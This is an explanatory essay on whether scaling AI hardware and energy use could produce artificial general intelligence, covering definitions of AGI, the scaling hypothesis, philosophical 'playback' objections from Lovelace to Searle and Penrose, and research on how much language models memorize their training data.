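# Whether scaling AI hardware and energy use leads to artificial general intelligence

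## What is being scaled, and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do the full range of cognitive work people do. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computer chips and the electricity to run them, partly because they believe that enough computation, with roughly their current methods, will produce AGI. Critics have two different objections to that belief.

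Some people argue that computers cannot become generally intelligent because a chip is a collection of switches, and billions of switches, however much energy they use, only play back logic that people put into them. Others object to the present method rather than to computers themselves. They accept that AI has improved as companies scaled it up, but they think the method lacks something, such as a way to keep learning after training, that more scaling will not supply. Answering one objection may not answer the other. Even a proof that computers can in principle do everything a brain does would not show that the present method can produce AGI.

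### From switches to language models

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current can pass between two of its terminals only when a third, the gate, has a suitable voltage. Since the output of one transistor can drive the gate of another, engineers can wire them into circuits that carry out logic. Two transistors in a row pass current only if both are on, which gives the logical operation AND, while two side by side pass current if either is on, which gives OR.

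Transistor circuits can do arithmetic on numbers written in binary. To add two binary digits, a circuit produces a sum digit, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and a carry digit, which is 1 when both are. Each takes a handful of transistors. Slightly larger circuits, chained so that each also takes in the carry from its neighbor, can add numbers of any length, and multiplication is repeated addition with the digits shifted. AI engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and call the total "compute". Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, has about 80 billion transistors and can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in AI training.

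A neural network is a very large arrangement of such arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 4. A model with many layers of units can have hundreds of billions of weights, which make up most of its "parameters". Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights rather than choosing their values themselves.

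Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts every parameter to make the correct tokens more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks that a person or a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the training program makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and compute goes into producing tokens, often including a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.

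*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that over the past year the later stages of training, which use synthetic RL tasks and curated data, have started to use more training compute than general pretraining. A few years ago, "scaling" mostly meant a bigger network and more text. It now includes growth at any stage of training, as long as the methods stay broadly the same.

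### How large the effort is

The largest AI data center in operation is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. The computing hardware there could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) as of November 2026, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The next largest are Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

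These figures cover only AI sites. They are estimates of capacity, not actual power use, and they exclude the power used for cooling. Epoch AI reckons that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An operator can split one data center among many jobs and customers, so a site's capacity is not necessarily the power available to a single training run.

If the New Carlisle hardware ran at full capacity for a year, it would use about 9 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 9 billion kilowatt-hours. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that all the world's data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, or about 1.5% of world electricity use. That total includes computing for e-mail, video and banking, so AI accounted for only part of it.

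The computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. It rose from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips in that month to about 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Musk's company, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published figure for a single model at the time. One H100 running at full speed would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation.

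The spending figures fit the question least closely because they cover whole capital budgets. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, up 84% from the year before (Quartz, 2026). After the first-quarter earnings reports of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, have since raised their plans. AI accounts for much of the increase, but the totals also include ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

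### Three meanings of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked it. Small changes in a definition's wording matter a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Three kinds of definition are enough to show how the answer about scaling can depend on which one is used.

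The economic definition is the most closely tied to the spending. OpenAI's charter, in wording that dates from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published this year put less weight on AGI. Under a definition like this, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills. If a company pretrained a model on records of every occupation and the model did most of the work better than people, it would be AGI, even if it were very bad at learning an occupation nobody had recorded. The definition's weak point, as Sarma and colleagues observe, is that it leaves unclear what counts as "most" and which tasks qualify.

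A psychometric definition is based on the abilities that psychologists test in people rather than on paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision and speed, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition. Each ability is worth 10%, and AGI requires 100%. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, scored 57%. A system that cannot store new long-term memories can score at most 90%, however strong its other abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could fall short of 100% and still displace many workers.

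François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejects both approaches in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that playing chess well is evidence of a general ability to learn in people, because they had to learn the game, but a chess program may rely entirely on its programmers' general ability. More broadly, with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at any given task without making the system better at handling something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its initial knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks lie from that experience. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests based on his ideas, shortens this to a definition of AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

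This definition is the least favorable of the three to scaling, at least to the older form of scaling. Ten times as much training data may well raise a model's skill, but the data also counts as experience, so the model's efficiency may not rise at all.

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and learning-based definitions did not, and the economic one was inconclusive for lack of evidence that the systems replace workers. One author did the scoring, without an independent check, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

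On the learning-based side, that evidence is now old. ARC-AGI-3, a test from 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the test's standard software setup and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between steps, and that it needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. These results count against the view that scaling could not solve such tests. They do not quite settle the matter on Chollet's terms, because counting actions inside a new game leaves out the enormous amount of training that came before it, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

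### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The case for scaling usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. He describes a pattern in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but later stops helping and may even get in the way. Then someone makes a breakthrough with a simpler method that can use far more computation.

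His examples come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In Sutton's view, the winning methods succeeded through search and learning, the two techniques that seem able to use any amount of computation.

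Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" makes a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. It compares general methods with hand-built knowledge, but does not claim that the general methods available in 2019, or in any other year, are the last we will need. Sutton ends by calling for systems that can discover things as people do, which leaves room for new learning algorithms. He also attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which explains only part of the current growth. According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, hardware improvements have increased compute per dollar about 1.5 times a year, while investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Together these increase total compute nearly fourfold each year, with most of the growth coming from higher spending.

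The scaling hypothesis goes further than Sutton did. In its strong form, it holds that large neural networks trained by present methods will reach general intelligence with enough parameters, data and compute, without any fundamentally new idea. Its main support is the record of the past decade, including the regular decline in models' prediction error as compute has risen. It also has some theoretical support. Genewein and colleagues point out that a network trained to predict vast and varied data approximates, with finite resources, an ideal predictor that mathematicians can define but no computer can run. They regard such arguments as incomplete and list continual learning and robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

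### Four claims that travel together

People who argue about whether "scaling works" are often defending or attacking different propositions. There are at least four:

- **Scaling improves AI.** More compute, parameters and data make systems more capable.
- **Scaling is necessary for AGI.** Nobody will get there with much less compute than the largest projects use.
- **Scaling present methods is sufficient for AGI.** Enough of the same will do it.
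- **Scaling will stay affordable for long enough.** Money, chips, power and data will last until the systems reach the required size.

Almost everyone in the technical debate now accepts that scaling improves AI, but they disagree about how much and at which tasks. It is less certain that AGI requires more hardware, because algorithms are also becoming more efficient. By the more cautious estimate in Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. A clever enough method might therefore reach AGI on existing hardware. Sutton's history of AI research is evidence against betting on that, since the clever methods that won were the ones that used more computation, but this pattern may not hold in future.

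The serious disagreement is over whether scaling is sufficient for AGI. Scaling could improve AI, and even be necessary for AGI, without being sufficient. Many experts accept that scaling helps but doubt that it is enough. Genewein and colleagues credit the recent success of AI to scaling, but also report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's combination of pretraining, fine-tuning and extra compute at inference falls short of human-level AGI. A column at Econlib, an economics website, similarly argues that Sutton was right about the direction but that scaling alone is not enough.

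Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether the current trajectory will continue from whether it leads toward AGI. A curve can improve for years and be evidence only about the first question. But the line between "present methods" and "new methods" is blurry, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The people Sarma and colleagues call scaling maximalists expect incremental improvements to algorithms along the way and treat them as incidental. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning and much longer working memory as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and think some such evolutions will be necessary. If a laboratory adds continual learning to a large language model next year and the result is AGI, those who thought present methods were enough and those who thought new ones were needed will probably both say they were right. The claim that scaling present methods is sufficient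 can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand which changes would count against it.

People who claim that scaling leads to AGI would also have to say how much compute they mean. "Enough compute" might mean a hundred times today's largest training runs or a trillion times, and a method that needs a trillion times as much could be sufficient in principle but impractical. Someone can therefore be confident that the method would work with enough compute and still doubt that it will produce AGI, because the money or electricity may run out first.

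## The argument that computers only play back logic

The objection to computers themselves is much older than language models. Most people, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, observed, believe that a computer that seems to think is only giving a superficial imitation of thought, because its designers built it to obey simple commands. Applied to today's data centers, the argument has five steps:

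1. A chip is a set of switches.
2. Switches do only what their logic dictates.
3. People supplied that logic.
4. So whatever comes out of a computer is a playback of human logic.
5. So more switches and more energy will give more playback, not intelligence.

Nobody disputes the claim about switches, and step 2 is nearly true. Hardware sometimes fails, and language models usually choose each token partly at random, but few people would expect intelligence to come from faults or randomness.

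The argument is ambiguous because "playback" can mean at least three things, and each needs a separate answer. It can mean reproducing stored output, as a music player does with a song. It can mean following fixed rules, as a pocket calculator does to work out 48,213 × 9,077 without having the answer stored. It can also mean recombining existing material, as in a collage, which may be a new picture even though every piece comes from someone else's. Computers clearly resemble the calculator, but the conclusion that they can never produce anything new relies on the comparison with the music player. People who apply the argument to language models often have something like the collage in mind.

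### Lovelace's engine

The best-known precursor of the argument dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, with long notes of her own. The article described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Menabrea's text, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, begins by dividing mathematics into a mechanical part, which follows invariable laws and so can be carried out by a machine, and a part that needs reasoning. In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace cautioned against exaggerated ideas about the engine, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

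Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine would calculate results rather than replay stored ones. She contrasted it with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could extend a table of numbers only after a person had worked out the first entries. The Analytical Engine needed only the sequence of operations, and nobody had to work out the formula beforehand. One set of punched cards would cover an infinite number of cases. Her example was the motion of the Moon, where the published calculations of about 295 coefficients agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. She also thought it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between musical notes as operations.

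Lovelace accepted that a machine could produce results nobody had seen, but denied that it could originate the method. She also wrote that the engine could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths", and a modern defender of her argument needs this part of the claim. Her engine followed a procedure that a person had already understood. She had no example of a machine that works out its own procedure, which would be a different case.

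### Stored answers

A machine that only replays stored answers is easy to imagine. Alan Turing (1950), who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, mentions one that contains a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He contrasts it with a machine that can discuss its sonnet and explain, for example, why "a spring day" would not do in place of "a summer's day". (It wouldn't scan.)

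*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a playback machine that could pass even that kind of examination. A large team of programmers lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies always make sense, but Block thinks that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

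The playback argument is right about Block's machine, but nobody could build the machine because there are too many possible conversations to store. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations.

A lookup table for a language model would be smaller but no more practical. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion, possible inputs two tokens long. For inputs of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of the 10^470 sequences are gibberish, so a table could leave them out. But if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 sequences, or 10^20 for every atom. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12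 numbers in which to store everything it needs, far too few to hold such a table.

A collection of a hundred trillion tokens contains at most 10^14 different passages of 100 tokens, so an ordinary new paragraph from a user will almost certainly not be among them. The model therefore can't look up a reply in its training data. It has to calculate one from its parameters, which were set by the training program rather than written by a programmer.

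Block could ignore these numbers because he was attacking a definition. Some philosophers and AI researchers defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A claim about what real chips can do has to take size into account. Block also rejected the general playback argument. He expected the builders of an intelligent machine to give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he thought its intelligence would then be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if it is mainly their parents' work. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* therefore supports the narrower conclusion that how a system produces its answers matters to whether it is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even that, tracing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior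 rather than to its inner processes.

The playback argument does not require a complete table. Block himself suggested that a hybrid might do as well as most people in a conversation test, by combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning "you" into "I". A language model might be such a hybrid, with an enormous partial memory and very good tricks for adapting what is in it. The size of the universe rules out a model that has stored all its answers, but it does not rule out a hybrid, so any given answer may still be a copy. Researchers have to measure how often that happens.

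### Fixed rules

A defender of the argument can also give up the claim that people stored the machine's answers and say instead that people wrote the rules that lead to them. On this view, the machine only works out the consequences of what people put in.

Turing thought that this argument underrated the work of drawing out consequences. He suggested that people who say machines can never surprise anyone assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact, which nobody does. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to study the answers and predict the next one. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page or two, but people have been exploring their consequences for centuries.

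Turing's more important reply was about learning. He proposed writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which makes Lovelace's remark that a machine does what we know how to order it to do seem strange. Turing did not think she had made a mistake, because the evidence available in 1843 gave her no reason to expect a learning machine, although the Analytical Engine could have imitated one with enough storage and speed.

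Turing also addressed the apparent paradox of how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react to anything. He answered that the learning procedure stays fixed while lesser, temporary rules change under it. Modern neural networks work this way, with a fixed training procedure that changes the network's parameters.

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, is hard for a defender of the argument to explain. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but no human games and no advice about strategy. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero began by playing more or less at random. As it played against itself repeatedly, the training program adjusted the network's parameters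 to bring its estimates closer to the moves that the search selected and to the results of the games. After this training, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that was already far stronger than any human player.

People wrote AlphaZero's rules, search and learning procedure, and decided that it should try to win. They did not supply its moves, and could not have, because none of them could play chess at that level. The playback argument therefore holds only if "people supplied that logic" covers everything that follows from what people supplied.

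Every move AlphaZero makes follows from its program, its random numbers and the rules of chess, and a person could work it out by hand given enough time. But if that makes the moves playback, then proving a theorem from the axioms of arithmetic is playback too. Playback would then include discoveries, so calling a computer's output playback would not show that it contains nothing new.

The argument may also apply to people. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behavior, which are laws of nature applied to the human body. Nobody has a complete set of rules of conduct, but this does not show that human behavior is free of natural laws. Turing thought we could never search long enough to conclude that no such laws exist. If physics determines how neurons fire, then human thought also follows from fixed rules, together with whatever genes, teachers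 and experience have supplied.

Defenders of the argument can best reply that a person designed the machine's rules for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the laws the brain follows. This difference in origin is real, but it is much less clear why it should limit what the machine can do. AlphaZero evidently plays chess better than its designers. Defenders can instead deny that the brain follows computable rules, but this is a claim about brains and needs its own evidence.

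### Recombined human material

AlphaZero does not settle the matter for language models, because they learn from an immense amount of human writing and may only recombine it. This is the most interesting form of the playback argument, and reasoning about switches cannot decide it. It could be true of some models but not others, or of a model's poems but not its proofs.

Whether something counts as playback also depends on the size of the pieces being reused. Every English book recombines the same letters, though hardly any is assembled from existing paragraphs. Most people give a student credit for proving something new by combining standard methods of proof they have learned. A defender of the argument therefore has to say which pieces the model is reusing and what it would have to do for its output to count as more than reuse. Researchers can then search the training data for those pieces,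 or set problems whose solutions nobody had published when training ended.

AlphaZero proves only that a machine can learn without recombining human work. Chess suits such a machine unusually well because the rules are exact and a program can score every game without human help. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has some of the same advantages, but a language model starts that training with habits learned from human text. Defenders of the playback argument can reasonably say that people supplied the patterns of reasoning even when the answer is new. Evidence on copying, and on mathematics that seems to be new, helps show how strong that reply is.

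### What more switches can add

The argument's final step, that more computing power only produces more playback, has a better defense than critics usually allow. Turing showed that any general-purpose digital computer can imitate any other, given a suitable program and enough time and storage, so they are all "in a sense equivalent". A data center with millions of chips therefore can't do anything that a slow computer couldn't do with enough time and storage. On this view, if the slow computer isn't intelligent, there is no reason to think a faster one would be.

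The reply is that equivalence holds between machines that run the same program. A bigger computer can finish programs, including training, that a small one could not finish within a human lifetime. Companies that scale up use the added computation to find different parameters, which amount to a different program, rather than to run an existing model faster. Energy alone adds nothing in a chip or a brain, but both need it to work.

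A property of the parts does not automatically carry over to the whole. A single switch doesn't understand anything, and as far as anyone knows neither does a single neuron. Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In a small pile the disturbance from one neutron dies away, but above a critical size it grows, and he wondered whether a machine could likewise reach a point where one idea leads to many others. He described such comparisons as recitations that tend to produce belief, not as convincing arguments. They do show that a system can behave very differently when it has more of the same parts. Finding out whether more computing power makes AI more general requires looking at the results of training larger models.

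### Ability and understanding

Some defenders would reply that a machine can perform brilliantly and still have no thoughts. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor makes this case in Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* (2019), quoting the philosopher Edward Feser at length. According to Feser, engineers exploit a parallel between logical relations and physical causes. They arrange currents so that the physical result matches the logical one, but the currents mean no more in themselves than those in a toaster. He compares a computer to scratch paper with logical symbols on it, where the intelligence belongs to the person who wrote them. Egnor concludes that all the logic "in" a computer "is really human logic". His earlier *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can't Think* (2018) argues that meaning is the hallmark of thought and that computation does not depend on it. A later Mind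 Matters article (2020) interprets Lovelace in the same way and holds that users and programmers provide all the meaning in a computation.

The most famous argument for a similar conclusion is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for choosing which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. Some of them are questions about a story, but he doesn't know that. The rules are so good that people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing. Searle argues that a computer running a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand anything either. In his words, its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning rules for arranging them but no content.

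Critics often answer that Searle is only one part of a system, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorize the rule book and do all the calculations in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can respond that the memorized program is a second system in the same head, which understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't, but Searle sees no independent reason to believe this. Other critics propose a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines running that program with water pipes and valves, and argues that it would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. Philosophers have argued over these replies for more than four decades.

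Searle's position only partly supports the playback argument. He thinks that brains are machines and that "only a machine could think". In his view, a man-made machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that running a program is ever enough. So being made of parts that obey physical laws doesn't rule out thought, and the argument from switches needs a further reason to treat chips differently from neurons.

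Searle's argument also places no limit on how well a computer can perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer can make it appear to understand language but not really understand it, from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. Both conclusions allow for a computer that answers perfectly, as the thought experiment assumes. Forecasts of AGI are mostly about ability, meaning whether a system could do most paid work, match an educated adult on a range of tests, or learn new tasks as efficiently as people do. Such a system could arrive next year even if Searle is right about understanding. Forecasters don't need to settle whether it would understand anything, though that question matters a good deal for other reasons.

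The best reply from a defender of the argument is that understanding lets people handle cases that no rule covers, so a machine without it must eventually fail. This may be true, but it is a prediction about ability, which tests can confirm or refute. The Chinese Room does not support it, because the man in the room never gives a wrong answer. Egnor accepts that people can benefit enormously from what he calls the AI act.

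### Whether minds are computable

A stronger objection would also limit what computers can do. If human thought involves something that no computer program could carry out, then adding more chips may never produce AGI, however well the programs running on them learn.

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose has defended this view since the late 1980s, using a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic, a statement that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. A mathematician who knows that the rules are consistent can still see that the statement is true. A theorem-proving program amounts to such a set of rules, so Penrose concludes that no program can capture everything mathematicians can see. He looks for the explanation in undiscovered physics.

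Turing had already answered an earlier form of the argument. He had in mind his own theorem that, for any given computer, there are yes-or-no questions about the behavior of computers that it will answer wrongly or never answer. He replied that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, and catching one machine in an error does not show that a person can outdo all machines. The argument is weak because it assumes that the mathematician knows the rules are consistent. This may be reasonable for a short list of axioms, but nobody could tell by inspection that a program as complicated as a brain, or a large neural network, never contradicts itself, and a learning machine may in fact do so.

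Penrose replies that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they could establish beyond doubt in principle. This replaces actual mathematicians with an ideal one, and the dispute is over whether a program could match that ideal. Even if he is right, the practical limit may be small, because a system could miss every truth of the kind Gödel constructed and still do most of the work that people do, including most mathematics.

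Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) summarizes and criticizes their argument. They argue that AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the brain, which is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate it in software. But no mathematical model can accurately predict a complex system, they say, because its behavior depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information that matters. They conclude that AGI is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

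Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a practical difficulty with today's mathematics and called it a logical impossibility. They compare their claim to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no proof of that kind. Some of the experts they cite on complex systems call such systems "algorithmic". Rapaport also questions the need to emulate a brain. An emulation copies the brain's internal procedure, while a simulation only has to produce the same behavior, by any method. AGI needs at most a simulation, which can fall anywhere in the range of human ability and need not reproduce a particular person.

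Landgrebe and Smith argue that a rough model is not enough, because the errors of an approximation grow exponentially and an inadequate model of language will fail when it matters, for instance by asking a routine question in response to an urgent cry for help. They also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport, who distinguishes processing language from understanding it, replies that ChatGPT arguably produces such responses.

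The point about growing errors is harder to dismiss, since AI systems do make strange mistakes in unusual situations. But it applies most strongly to a system that has to predict far ahead without new observations. A person driving across a city can't predict the traffic either, and manages by watching the road and correcting course. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable, and would instead compare the total number of serious accidents involving human drivers and self-driving cars.

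## Whether language models repeat their training data or go beyond it

Comparing a language model's output with its training data can help show whether the output copies that data, rearranges it or goes beyond it.

Verbatim recall means reproducing a training passage word for word, or nearly so. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) gave a model from Meta's Llama 3 70B family the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and had it continue. The result was very close to the entire book.

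Recombining pieces of training data is one way of repeating it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes an engineer who asked a startup's AI platform to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The platform proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. The idea probably wasn't new, since scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, but the particular design may have been. When the article's writer and editor gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar.

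Generalization is correct performance on cases unlike those seen in training. Two twelve-digit numbers can be paired in about 10^24 ways, while the largest training sets contain perhaps 10^14 tokens. A model that reliably adds such numbers has therefore learned a method of addition rather than memorized the answers. But people invented that method, so someone who thinks models only repeat their training data can still call this fine-grained recombination.

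### How often models copy

One can test a model for verbatim recall by giving it the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues with the original words. But a match doesn't prove that the model stored the passage, because some text is easy to predict.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test for memorization can mislead people. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and counted success as a sign of memorization. It worked on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues then used the method to make the same model produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's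 line, but this method couldn't show that it had.

To correct for this, Cooper and colleagues run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was just good prediction. They count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to nearly all comparable new passages. This limits false positives, but it may miss some passages that the model has stored.

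Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared ordinary use with deliberate attempts to extract training text in three open models, searching each model's full training data for its output. When the prompts were ordinary sentences absent from that data, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of a training passage at least 50 tokens long. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.52%.

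Models repeat short phrases from their training data much more often. With ordinary prompts, the longest exact match in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens. With no prompt, or only a single common word, the models generally copied about as much as they did when researchers deliberately tried to extract training data. Most of the copied text was software licenses, code and templates, which occur many times in the training data.

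Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between books, too. *Alice* is an extreme case, and Ma and colleagues extracted more from popular books than from obscure ones. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorized a few entire books, while most models had memorized little of some others. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports obtaining nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the study tested only fourteen books.

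*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites some estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending heavily on the model, the data and the test. Models clearly do reproduce some training text word for word, but this accounts for a small part of what they produce in ordinary use. Searches for exact matches miss close paraphrases, which a reader might reasonably call copying.

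### How much a model can store

Another way to approach the question is to ask how much text would fit in a model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by treating the model as a compression program. A good predictor of a message can encode it in fewer bits, because it needs to record only what it could not have predicted. The amount that a model has memorized is the saving:

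memorization = bits needed to encode the data without the model − bits needed with it

Morris and colleagues first trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits of information. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. The researchers kept enlarging the training set until the total amount memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

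If a model with a trillion parameters had the same capacity per parameter, it could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. For training data of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.24 bits per token. Recording a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits without compression, so the model could hold only about 1.5% of the text.

This makes the gap look larger than it is, because real text is much easier to compress than random tokens. If we assume for illustration that good prediction reduces storage to 3 bits per token, the model could hold about 8% of the text. In practice it would hold less, because the knowledge of language that makes the text predictable also takes up capacity.

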